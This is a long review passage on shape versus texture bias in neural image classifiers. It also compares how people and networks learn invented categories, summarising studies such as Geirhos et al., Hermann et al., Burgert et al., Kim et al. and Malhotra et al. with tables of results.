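1. Collect 160 photographs of objects, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, car and clock, and 48 pictures of textures, three for each category. An animal's texture is a patch of skin or fur. The texture of a manufactured object is often many copies of it side by side. Use only pictures that four ImageNet networks classify correctly.
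2. Combine an object with a texture by style transfer. This procedure uses a network's activations to produce an image that has the layout of one picture and the fine patterns of another.
3. Show the 1,280 resulting images to people and to the four networks, and have them choose one of the 16 categories.

Ten people took part. They saw each image for a fraction of a second and then clicked on an icon for a category. The instructions told them that there was no right or wrong answer. The score is

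shape bias = shape choices / (shape choices + texture choices)

Answers that match neither the shape nor the texture do not count.

| | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

To test whether the training images caused the bias toward texture, Geirhos and colleagues gave every ImageNet photograph the style of a randomly chosen painting. This mostly preserves outlines but makes local patterns useless for predicting the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these stylised images had a shape bias of 81%.

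A control experiment confirmed that stylising images removes useful local patterns, so a network has to combine information from distant parts of the image. A network that can only combine evidence from patches of 9 × 9 pixels ranked the right label in its top five for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, but for only 10.0% of stylised images when trained and tested on those. Tiny patches are therefore enough to label most of ImageNet, so ordinary training does little to make a network learn an object's overall shape.

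Stylised training also made ResNet-50 more robust to almost every distortion tested, though not to blur. Its top-five accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 92.9% to 82.6%. Training on both kinds of image together, then on ordinary ones alone, avoided this loss.

### Crops, colour changes and blur

In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) traced much of ImageNet classifiers' bias toward texture to data augmentation, the routine practice of randomly altering each training image so that the network sees more variety. The standard alteration cuts out a random part of the photograph, sometimes as little as 8% of its area, and enlarges it to full size. A crop from a photograph of a cat may show only fur and still be labeled "cat". Cropping therefore makes shape a less reliable clue to the label but mostly preserves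 texture.

When Hermann and colleagues always used the centre of the photograph instead, the shape bias of a ResNet-50 rose from 19.5% to 28.4%. They then kept random crops but added other alterations one after another (all figures in per cent):

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Named the shape | Named the texture | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with random crops | 19.5 | 11.7 | 48.4 | 76.6 |
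| + colour changes | 25.8 | 15.3 | 44.2 | 76.9 |
| + blur | 30.7 | 17.2 | 38.8 | 76.8 |
| + noise | 36.1 | 20.1 | 35.5 | 75.9 |
| + crops of at least 64% of the image | 48.7 | 29.1 | 30.7 | 73.5 |
| + alterations applied more often | 55.2 | 33.3 | 27.1 | 72.0 |
| + training three times as long | 62.2 | 38.3 | 23.3 | 71.1 |

The last two networks classified images by shape more often than by texture, even though they had not been trained on stylised images. They were also more accurate than the standard network on drawings of ImageNet objects, but less accurate on ordinary photographs.

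Other parts of the design mattered less. Replacing convolution with attention, a mechanism that weights image positions by their content, left the shape bias at about 20%. A network trained with SimCLR, which learns without labels by matching altered copies of a picture, reached 37.0%. But a network trained with labels on pictures altered the same way reached 40.4%, so the alterations probably explain most of SimCLR's advantage.

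Networks that classify by texture still represent shape. Hermann and colleagues fitted linear probes to the last convolutional layer of an ImageNet-trained AlexNet. The probes identified the shape in 77.9% of the conflict images and the texture in 65.6%, where chance was 6.25%. Shape was harder to decode from later layers. As with the birds in Waterbirds, the network contained much of the information about shape, but its output made little use of it.

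### Learning shape alone and in competition

Hermann and colleagues concluded that the texture bias comes from training on ImageNet, not from a built-in preference of convolutional networks. As part of their evidence, they trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on images of large letters made of small copies of another letter, such as an H built from many S's. Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones.

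In that experiment, however, only one of the two letters predicted the label, so it showed that networks can learn shape, but not which feature they learn when both predict the label. *Teaching deep networks to see shape* (Jarvers and Neumann, 2024) tested this with simple drawings. In one dataset, all horizontal rectangles were red or blue, and all vertical ones were green or magenta. In others, the slant of stripes inside the shape replaced colour as the second feature. VGG-19, ResNet-50 and two transformer networks learned colour or stripes and ignored shape. When the features conflicted, almost none of their answers matched the shape.

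Jarvers and Neumann then removed colour and stripes, so that only shape predicted the label. Small convolutional networks now learned the task almost perfectly, while some other architectures failed. A network can therefore fail to use shape because of competing features or because of its own design.

Jarvers and Neumann use the neural tangent kernel to explain how colour and texture compete with shape. In networks that used colour or texture, when a training step on one image strongly affected the output for another, the two images tended to belong to the same class, so the steps reinforced each other. In networks that used shape, such pairs did not tend to share a class. When they weakened this reinforcement for colour and texture, networks could learn shape.

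These results limit the claim that ImageNet causes texture bias, because the networks were never trained on ImageNet. They also differ from Hermann and Lampinen's finding that probes decoded shape better than texture when the two were redundant. The two studies used different shapes and textures, and Hermann and Lampinen measured what networks represent rather than the answers they give. Networks probably don't favor shape or texture in a fixed order across all stimuli.

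### Removing one feature at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object to the conflict images. A "chair texture" made of many chairs also contains the contours and colours of chairs. The texture fills the background as well as the object, so it takes up more of the picture than the shape. The icons that people clicked on showed outlines, which may have steered their answers towards shape. The icons can hardly explain the whole gap between people and networks, but the first two objections apply directly to the networks' scores.

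Burgert and colleagues therefore avoided conflicts altogether. They took 800 ordinary photographs from the same 16 categories and weakened one kind of information at a time:

- Global shape: cut the picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffle the pieces.
- Local shape: do the same with a 6 × 6 grid, which also breaks up smaller parts of the object.
- Texture: apply a filter that smooths surfaces but preserves strong edges.
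- Colour: convert the picture to shades of grey.

Twenty people classified the pictures by clicking on written category names. The table shows what percentage of their original accuracy people and networks kept:

| | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
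| ResNet-50, newer training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| ConvNeXtV2 (newer convolutional network) | 95 | 65 | 93 | 97 |
| EfficientNet | 87 | 24 | 89 | 99 |
| ViT (vision transformer) | 93 | 64 | 92 | 98 |
| CLIP (trained on images with captions) | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

The standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy without texture but only 28% without local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape. With longer training and stronger augmentation, the same architecture kept 62% without local shape, so the larger drop was not inherent to the architecture. However, EfficientNet kept only 24% despite newer training.

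The columns are not directly comparable, because the alterations differ in strength. Burgert and colleagues found that the texture filter left about half of the fine detail, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the edge structure. The shuffle also adds false edges between the pieces. Part of the difference between 80% and 28% may therefore be due to the shuffle being more severe.

Comparing people and networks within a column avoids this problem because both classified the same pictures. The standard ResNet-50 lost more accuracy than people did in every column. The gap was 49 percentage points for local shape and 18 for texture, so this network depended more than people did on texture as well as local shape.

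Texture also mattered more when the categories were finer. With ImageNet's original 1,000 classes, which include many breeds of dog, a ResNet-50 kept an average of 62% of its accuracy without texture and 24% without local shape. Local shape mattered more than texture in 88% of the classes. Corn, zebras and spider's webs were among the classes that depended unusually little on local shape.

Which features ResNet-50s relied on most varied with the kind of image. Those trained on aerial and satellite images depended more on texture, which is a sensible way to recognise fields or residential areas. Those trained on medical images depended more on colour, except where the images were greyscale.

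### Choosing a feature and relying on it

The two experiments measure different things, which is why their results seem to contradict each other. Suppose a network adds up points for each category. A cat's shape gives "cat" 3 points, a cat's fur gives it 4, and an elephant's skin gives "elephant" 4. In an ordinary photograph, "cat" gets 7 points. Without the fur it still gets 3, more than any other category, so the network still answers correctly. If elephant skin replaces the fur, "elephant" wins by 4 points to 3. The network therefore has a shape bias of 0% on images like this one, even though it can classify ordinary photographs without texture.

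A conflict test shows which feature outweighs the other when they disagree. A removal test shows whether the remaining features are enough when one is missing. (Accuracy is a coarse measure of this. In the example, removing the fur costs "cat" more than half its points, but the answer does not change.)

People's results also differ between the two tests. They chose shape in 95.9% of the conflicts, but they lost only about 3% of their accuracy when pictures were shuffled in a 3 × 3 grid, which destroys the overall outline. The second result does not show that people prefer texture to shape. Burgert and colleagues' title is therefore too strong. Their experiments cast doubt on the idea that networks recognise ordinary photographs mainly by texture, but they do not show that networks would choose shape in a fair conflict.

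### Unreadable images and a misleading ratio

*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, by Kim, Lee and colleagues (March 2026), examines whether the original conflicts between shape and texture were fair. They asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in the original test images. People got the shape right 78% of the time and the texture only 42%. In one image, elephant skin made a keyboard's shape unrecognisable. In others, the texture was hard to identify.

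Geirhos and colleagues themselves noted that many of their images seemed hard to recognise. Someone who cannot make out the texture can only name the shape, whatever they would prefer, so the shapes being easier to recognise than the textures probably raised people's shape score.

Kim and colleagues also object to the formula. A network that names the shape in 8% of the images and the texture in 2% has a shape bias of

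8 / (8 + 2) = 80%

A network that names the shape in 80% and the texture in 20% has the same score:

80 / (80 + 20) = 80%

The first network recognises almost nothing in these images, while the second always recognises one of the two features. Shape bias can rise while a network gets worse at recognising shapes, if it gets worse at textures faster. Kim and colleagues stored the weights of several ResNets with less and less precision. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell, but shape bias on the conflict images rose. On a new set of images, the networks became worse at recognising both shapes and textures.

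This objection does not apply to Hermann and colleagues' results, because they also reported shape and texture classifications separately. The share of images their network classified by shape rose from 11.7% to 38.3%, so the network had become better at using shape, not just less likely to use texture.

A third problem is the restriction to 16 categories. If a network's first three guesses are "rabbit", "cat" and "dog", and rabbit is not among the 16, the test records "cat". Kim and colleagues found that a collection of ImageNet-trained convolutional networks had average accuracies of 20% for shape and 30% for texture with the restriction, and 4% and 21% with all 1,000 labels allowed. Using these averages in the formula gives a shape bias of 40% with the restriction and 16% without it, so the restriction seems to have hidden some of the texture bias.

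Their replacement test uses separate images for the two features. Shape images show white contours on black, for objects such as hourglasses. Texture images consist of rearranged patches from inside an object such as a strawberry. People named 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures. For each image, a network scores 1 if the right label is its first guess, 1/2 if it is the second, 1/100 if it is the hundredth, and so on. The average is the network's sensitivity to that feature, and

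shape preference = shape sensitivity / (shape sensitivity + texture sensitivity)

On this test, a standard ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 49%, compared with 77% on the original images. The new figure is not a fair measure of the network's general preference either. Kim and colleagues selected ten categories with distinctive shapes and ten others with distinctive textures, so the nearly even result partly reflects how recognisable they made each set. The test also measures each feature separately, because shape and texture never compete in the same image.

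Kim and colleagues validated their new test by checking that it agreed with expectations, such as that adversarial training should not change a classifier's preference between shape and texture. The original test showed that adversarial training increased shape bias, which they count against that test, but the increase might be real. The more useful part of their proposal is measuring sensitivity to shape and sensitivity to texture separately. Among ResNet-50s trained in different ways, those more accurate on ImageNet tended to be more sensitive to both.

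### What survives of the original claim

When an image's shape suggests one label and its texture another, standard ImageNet networks classify by texture much more often than people do. Later groups have reproduced this result, but mostly with the same flawed images, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Jarvers and Neumann's drawings provide independent evidence of a bias toward texture, at least for simple stripes.

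Geirhos and colleagues described texture bias in convolutional networks as "not by design but induced by ImageNet training data", and their stylised training demonstrated this. Burgert and colleagues' results mainly refute a stronger claim that became popular later, that all convolutional networks have a fixed texture bias.

The word "texture" also now seems too narrow, because some of what the conflict test counted as texture was probably small pieces of shape, such as the contours of the many chairs. Results from the network that saw only tiny patches and the one that failed on shuffled pictures both suggest that standard ImageNet training favours local information, such as a patch of fur or the outline of an eye. Neither test supports using shape bias as a general measure of how a network recognises ordinary photographs.

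### Training on an infant's view of the world

Newborn babies see a blurred, faint and almost colourless world, and their vision takes years to mature. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, tested whether networks benefit from a similar start. They collected measurements of human vision from birth to age 25 and altered the training images to match, so that each pass through the data stood for one or more months of life:

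- Sharpness: blur the image, less and less as the simulated age increases.
- Contrast: split the image into waves of different widths, delete those whose strength is below a threshold, and put the rest back together. The threshold falls with age.
- Colour: mix the image with a grey version of itself. If S is the sensitivity to colour at a given age, from 0 to 1, the network sees S × colour image + (1 − S) × grey image.

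Lu and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories, and tested them only on images of normal quality. Ordinary training gave a shape bias of 34%, and the version of their method that most favoured shape gave 90%. A milder version reached 70% and was slightly more accurate on ecoset than the ordinary network (65.0% against 63.0%).

Earlier work had concentrated on blur, but contrast turned out to be the main cause. In a version where all three changes together gave a shape bias of 85%, contrast alone gave 73%. Blur alone gave only 41%, and blur with colour 44%. Lu and colleagues' explanation is that the strong, broad waves carry an object's overall structure, while weak ones carry mostly texture. Deleting the weak ones leaves the network with little else to learn from. The order of events helped too, since shuffling the simulated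 ages produced a weaker preference for shape. (The next section discusses whether such a preference survives when a network learns a new task.)

Shape bias here is the disputed score, measured on the original conflict images, so the case for the method depends more on a separate test called IllusionBench. It contains 6,874 pictures of scenes whose elements are arranged to form one of 16 hidden shapes. An ordinary ResNet-50 named the hidden shape in 8.7% of the pictures. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with the simulated childhood named it in 36.2%, and it named the scene much less often than other networks did.

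A ResNet-50 trained on stylised images named only 14.3% of the hidden shapes, although stylised training produces a high shape bias. So a network can learn to ignore texture in the conflict test without becoming good at recognising an overall arrangement. The score of 36.2% is a clear improvement but still low for a task that Lu and colleagues say people find effortless.

### Vision-language models

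Models trained on both images and text give different results on different tests. CLIP, which learns by matching pictures with their captions, came closer to people than any other network that Burgert and colleagues tested on their altered photographs. Kim and colleagues found a significant preference for shape in three models from OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, while tests with the original conflict images showed no clear preference. But the two CLIP models that Lu and colleagues tested named only 15.5% and 16.7% of the hidden shapes. A model can evidently keep up with people on shuffled photographs without being able to see a shape that is spread across a whole scene.

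Chatbots that accept pictures did little better, even when the prompt told them to look for a shape. Gemini 2.0 Flash named 21.2% of the hidden shapes, GPT-4o 15.2% and Llama 4 Scout 12.5%. Much stronger models have since succeeded all three, so these figures are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. But they show that training on far more data had not by itself given those three models the ability that a small network acquired from a different sequence of images.

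## People and networks on the same category-learning task

The test with the elephant-skinned cat used categories that people had learned from everyday life and networks had learned from ImageNet, so a difference in their answers could come from the examples or from the learner. Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022), in *Feature blindness*, reduced this problem by teaching people and networks the same invented categories.

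### Five categories made of coloured patches

Each image showed 30 to 55 small coloured patches on a white background. The patches formed five straight segments, one long and four short. Each of the five categories had its own arrangement of segments, which Malhotra and colleagues call its shape. The number, size and position of the patches varied, so no two images were identical.

A second feature also indicated the category. It was different in each of four versions of the experiment:

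- Patch location: one patch of a certain colour always appeared at a certain place.
- Segment colour: one of the five segments always had a certain colour.
- Patch size: the patches had a certain average size.
- Overall colour: all patches had the same colour, which differed between categories.

Neither feature was spurious, since the invented categories had no meaning beyond the labels.

Twenty-five people took part in each version, and each completed five rounds of 60 training trials followed by 40 test trials. On each training trial, they saw an image for one second, chose a category and then learned the right answer. The test trials gave no feedback and used four kinds of images. Some had both features, as in training. Conflict images combined the shape of one category with the second feature of another. Others had only the shape, and the rest had only the second feature, with the segments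 scattered.

On the first three kinds, Malhotra and colleagues counted an answer as right if it matched the shape. On the last kind, it had to match the second feature. The four scores together show which feature a learner uses:

| Learner uses | Both features | Conflict | Shape only | Second feature only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | high | high | high | low |
| Second feature | high | low | low | high |
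| Both | high | medium | high | high |
| Neither | low | low | low | low |

Guessing gives a score of 20%. A low conflict score alone would not show whether the learner had followed the second feature or learned nothing.

Malhotra and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, already pretrained on ImageNet, on the same kinds of image. They also calculated the answers of an ideal statistical learner, which counts how often each value of a feature occurs in each category:

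p(value k | category) = (N_k + 1) / (N + K)

N is the number of examples of the category so far, N_k is how many of them had value k, and K is the number of possible values. The learner multiplies these probabilities over the features and applies Bayes' rule. After 300 trials, it has seen about 60 examples of each category. With five shapes and five overall colours, the usual value then has a probability of 61/65 and every other value has a probability of 1/65. In a conflict image, the shape favours one category and the colour favours another, each by 61 to 1, so both categories end up with a probability of almost 50%.

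This learner receives the shape as a number from 1 to 5, so it doesn't have to find the shape among the patches. Its answers show how much information the examples contain, but not how easy that information is to extract.

### When shape competes with another feature

Shape and a second feature each predicted the category perfectly, and people scored between 70% and 89% on images that had both. When the second feature was patch location, segment colour or patch size, they did about as well on conflict images and on images with only shape as on images with both. They scored 20% to 24%, no better than guessing, on images with only the second feature. The ResNet-50 did well with only the second feature, much worse with only shape, and at or below chance on conflict images.

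Malhotra and colleagues then scattered the segments in 20% of the training images, so that shape was available in only 80% of them while the second feature still predicted the category perfectly. People still used shape and scored 18% to 24% on the other three features. The network relied almost entirely on the second feature, and in most versions its accuracy on shape alone fell close to chance. The change matters little for the ideal learner. If it ignores the images without a shape, it still has about 48 examples per category, so the odds from shape are 49 to 1 instead of 61 to 1.

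The exception was overall colour. Twelve people relied mainly on shape, 13 relied mainly on colour, and almost nobody used both. Their average scores were therefore in the middle on three of the four kinds of image, which could be mistaken for each person using both features. In Clement's older experiment with redundant attributes, about 40% of the students learned both. When shape was less predictive, 7 people relied on shape and 18 on colour. People may therefore respond to predictivity too, although with 25 people in each group this shift could be chance.

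### Learning without a shape

In a further experiment, none of the images had a consistent shape. Ten people learned each of the other features over 500 trials:

| Only predictive feature | People's test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Overall colour | 98.67% |
| Patch size | 52.40% |
| Segment colour | 21.47% |
| Patch location | 17.47% |

The ResNet-50 learned all four. The last two results might mean that people never thought of the right feature, so Malhotra and colleagues told new participants what to look for and showed them two examples. They also showed each image for three seconds and raised the bonus for good answers. People again scored above chance for patch size and at chance for segment colour and patch location. Participants could see the patches well enough, since people in a pilot study who had just seen a highlighted patch could click on the same position in another image, typically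 missing by a quarter of the patch's width.

These results separate two effects that look alike in the first experiments. People could learn patch size by itself, but learned nothing about it when shape was present, even with three seconds per image, so the features compete, much like in overshadowing. People could not learn segment colour or patch location even without a competing feature, so the fact that they ignored those two is weak evidence that they prefer shape. Malhotra and colleagues acknowledge that a shape bias cannot explain this part of the "blindness".

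The accuracies in the table also measure how available each feature is to people, independently of competition with shape. Overall colour, the easiest feature, was the only one that many people used instead of shape. People and networks may therefore both tend to adopt the more available feature, but differ in which features are available to them.

### Why stylised pretraining did not preserve the shape bias

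Malhotra and colleagues repeated the experiments with a ResNet-50 pretrained on stylised images, which gave it a shape bias. It did better on shape alone than the ordinary network had. But it still relied on the second feature when that feature was more predictive, even when they froze the first 49 of its 50 layers.

The training procedure may explain this result. Training on stylised images can make shape easier to read from a network's activations, but it does not require later categories to depend on shape. To teach the network new categories, the researchers had to replace its last layer, which removed the weights that had favoured shape. The new layer learned whatever lowered the loss. A classifier that used only shape would have to guess on the 20% of training images that had no shape, so it could get at most 80% + 20%/5 = 84% right. Its errors on those images would keep pushing the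 weights towards the second feature. The frozen layers must still have encoded that feature, or the last layer could not have used it.

### Memory and a lifetime of experience

Malhotra and colleagues conclude that the shape bias has different sources in people and networks: cognitive limits constrain people, while the statistics of the training data determine what networks learn. Their experiments directly show only that the human bias survived a change in the data and the network's did not. The human bias could still have come from data, because a bias learned that way can be hard to change.

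Limited working memory could explain why people failed to learn segment colour. A learner could remember all five colours in an image and cross out those missing from the next image of the same category. If the four uninformative segments take their colours at random from 15, each of those colours has a 24% chance (1 − (14/15)⁴) of reappearing in the next example. On average, about one of the four wrong candidates remains after the second example and 0.2 after the third. With perfect memory, three or four examples per category would usually be enough. But the categories appear in mixed order, so at the start a learner has to keep track of up to 25 colours, five for each category.

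This explanation fits the finding that telling people the feature did not help, since they still had to match the colours to categories. It is plausible but untested, because none of the experiments varied the memory load, for example by using two segments instead of five.

The participants also brought a lifetime of experience with objects. *Changes in Visual Object Recognition Precede the Shape Bias* describes an attentional learning account in which children learn the shape bias from the categories they already know. If this account is right, the human bias also began with the statistics of the environment. Children extend names for nonsolid substances by material rather than shape, and according to *REFRESH*, this preference also seems to reflect the structure of categories in the world.

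Malhotra and colleagues reply that the stylised pretraining also gave the network a shape bias, which the network then lost. That is a fair point about how long the bias lasts, but pretraining taught the network one fixed set of categories, whereas children have repeatedly learned new categories and found that shape usually worked. The network also may not have had an equivalent sense of shape. Malhotra, Dujmović and colleagues later found, in *Human Shape Representations Are Not an Emergent Property of Learning to Classify Objects*, that networks trained on large sets of objects lacked people's sensitivity to the relations between an object's parts. The shapes in the patch experiments consisted of such relations.

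The three networks they tested in 2022 (ResNet-50, VGG-16 and AlexNet) were also old designs. Newer ones can rely less on local features, as Burgert and colleagues found in their tests.

### What counts as a fair comparison

In the main experiments, people saw each of 300 training images once, while the network trained repeatedly on 2,000 images until its loss stopped falling. The network favoured the second feature from early on, so stopping sooner might not have changed the result. But Malhotra and colleagues accept that some people might have switched to patch size with more training.

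In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) explains differences between people and machines by separating competence, what a system knows, from performance, what it does under particular constraints. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that seems to float than at one resting on a surface, so their clumsiness had hidden what they knew. Other differences remain after researchers remove the obstacle. Nim, a chimpanzee whose vocal tract was unsuited to speech, learned some signs of American Sign Language but not its grammar. Firestone therefore recommends giving machines human-like limits, giving people machine-like limits, and adapting the task to each.

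People still failed in the experiment that gave them such help through instructions and longer viewing times. But Firestone's examples of performance constraints include limited working memory, and if memory was the obstacle, people might manage the segment-colour task with pencil and paper. Malhotra and colleagues would still want a model of human vision to fail where people fail. Whether to remove the limit for people or copy it in the model depends on whether the comparison is about what people could learn or how they normally perform.

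Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, warn that adults have had a lifetime of visual experience, so their performance on a task cannot show how hard it was to learn. Earlier researchers had found that networks struggled to judge whether two shapes were the same, and some took this as evidence that networks need feedback connections. Funke and colleagues' ResNet-50 did well without such connections after it was pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on 28,000 examples.

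People and networks can score similarly on a task while using different features. In a test of whether an image contained a closed outline, people were right 88.4% of the time and a ResNet-50 99.95%. When the colour of the lines changed, the network's accuracy fell almost to chance, while people scored 90.5% on white lines instead of black. The network's definition of "closed" evidently depended on details that people ignored.

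Critics can also hold machines to a standard that people do not meet. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls this "anthropofabulation", which means comparing machines with an inflated idea of human competence. Testing people on the actual task helps prevent this, and *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* recommends giving people and algorithms the same trials.

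### Children and a network

In *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning*, Qiu and Leong (2026) set out to make a fair comparison in Firestone's sense. They taught six invented names for objects to 24 children aged five to seven. Each name referred to a category defined by size, shape or surface pattern. The children saw six pairs of objects for six seconds each, and the experimenter named the objects in one, three or all six pairs. The children then picked out the category's members from 12 new objects. A ResNet-18 learned from pairs of the same kind.

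The pairs also differed in how clearly they isolated the defining feature. In well-aligned pairs, a member and a non-member differed only in that feature, and two members had different colours. In poorly aligned pairs, a member and a non-member differed in other ways too, and two members shared a colour as well as the defining feature. Colour then became a rival explanation for the name. The table shows the average scores in per cent:

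| Feature | Alignment | Children, 1 named pair | Network, 1 named pair | Children, 6 named pairs | Network, 6 named pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | good | 69 | 91 | 100 | 90 |
| Size | poor | 56 | 100 | 48 | 100 |
| Shape | good | 100 | 53 | 96 | 80 |
| Shape | poor | 79 | 60 | 90 | 60 |
| Pattern | good | 100 | 68 | 100 | 90 |
| Pattern | poor | 81 | 72 | 82 | 93 |

When the pairs were well aligned and six were named, the children and the network looked fairly similar. When the pairs were poorly aligned, size was hardest for the children and easiest for the network. A study that tested only one of these conditions could have reported either agreement or a striking difference, depending on which one it tested.

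The comparison was less equal than the design suggests. The network trained for 200 passes and, for unnamed pairs, received a signal indicating whether the two objects belonged together, whereas the children heard only "Look at these!". Qiu and Leong describe the children's score as the number of members found out of six, so a child who accepted every object would apparently have scored 100%. The network's score also counted mistakes on non-members. Each of the children's averages rests on only about eight results, so small differences in the table should not be taken seriously, though the children's difficulty with size is large enough to be.

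### A rule with exceptions

In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 207 people sort eight drawings of bugs into good and bad. The bugs varied in wings, body pattern and antennae. One of these features gave the right answer for six bugs and the wrong answer for the other two, which makes this a Type V task in Shepard's scheme. For each person, the researchers trained a small network on the same 240 trials in the same order, adjusting its weights once after each trial.

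People and networks both learned the one-feature rule first. When rule-following bugs and exceptions appeared in a constant mixture, people got only 44% of the exceptions right in the first block, because the rule gives the wrong answer for them. All 63 networks in this condition also fell below 50% on exceptions. The order of the examples affected how many learners ended up with the full definition, the rule plus its exceptions (in per cent):

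| Order of training | People | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptions become more common | 65.3 | 51.4 |
| Constant mixture | 44.4 | 41.3 |
| Exceptions become rarer | 19.4 | 29.2 |

Rubruck and colleagues retrained the networks with the same balanced block at the end of every training order. The benefit of introducing exceptions gradually remained, but the harm from the reverse order disappeared. At least in the networks, that harm came from forgetting exceptions that had not appeared recently.

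They attribute the benefit to compression. While a network follows the simple rule, its activations mostly vary along one direction, and the features needed for the exceptions have little effect. More exceptions later in training help separate the activations along a second direction. To test this, they first taught networks either a one-feature rule or an XOR rule on other bugs. By a standard measure, activations then varied along 1.09 directions after the one-feature rule and 2.93 after XOR. Introducing exceptions gradually raised accuracy on them by 5.1 percentage points in networks first taught the one-feature rule and by 1.8 points in those first taught XOR.

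The same manipulation had a similar effect on 1,027 people. Gradual introduction raised the share who used the full definition in the last block from 41.7% to 78.8% after the simple rule, and from 51.4% to 73.4% after XOR. The researchers could not observe compression in people directly and inferred it from reaction times.

People and networks agreed more closely here than in the patch experiments, but the task removed a major source of disagreement. Each network received the three features as three numbers, all equally easy to extract, while the ResNet-50 had to find its features in pixels. Rubruck and colleagues also chose the networks' learning rate, noise and rate of random answers to match people's accuracy. But they did not separately tune the networks to show the benefit of gradual exceptions, which appeared in 34 of the 35 settings they tried.

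The pretraining result is also relevant to the ResNet-50's loss of its shape bias. When exceptions appeared in a constant mixture, networks that had first learned the simple rule still did slightly worse on the exceptions at the end of training than networks that had first learned XOR (70.8% against 73.8%). Earlier learning can therefore still affect a network that trains on a new task for only as long as a person does.

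### Rule-like and rotated categories

A network can also learn new categories without changing its weights, which lets it keep its earlier preferences. In *Curriculum Effects and Compositionality Emerge with In-Context Learning in Neural Networks*, Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2024) adapted a task from an earlier study of people. Each item had two features, comparable to the length and angle of a line, and each feature could take eight values. In the rule-like version, one feature decided the category, for example "A if the length is below 4". In the rotated version, the boundary ran diagonally, so the category depended on both features.

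People in the earlier study learned rule-like categories better when all examples of one category came before those of the other, but learned rotated categories better when the examples were mixed. A network trained from scratch learned both kinds of categories better with mixed examples, because learning the second category in a separate block made it forget the first.

Russin and colleagues then trained a network on many different rule-like tasks, each with its examples grouped by category. The network learned to solve new tasks from 32 examples in its input, with its weights frozen. It did better on rule-like categories than on rotated ones, and when the examples were grouped rather than mixed. When the researchers also let the weights change, the network reproduced both human patterns. It made almost no errors on rule-like categories with grouped examples, so its weights hardly changed.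 It made many errors on rotated categories, which changed the weights and caused forgetting unless the examples were mixed.

The network's preference for grouped examples came from the tasks Russin and colleagues chose for its earlier training, so the result does not explain why people have the same preference. But it does weaken the inference from the patch experiments. The ResNet-50 could learn a new category only by changing its weights, and those changes removed its preference for shape. A network that learns from examples in its input can keep an old preference and apply it to a new category, as long as the preference leads to few errors.
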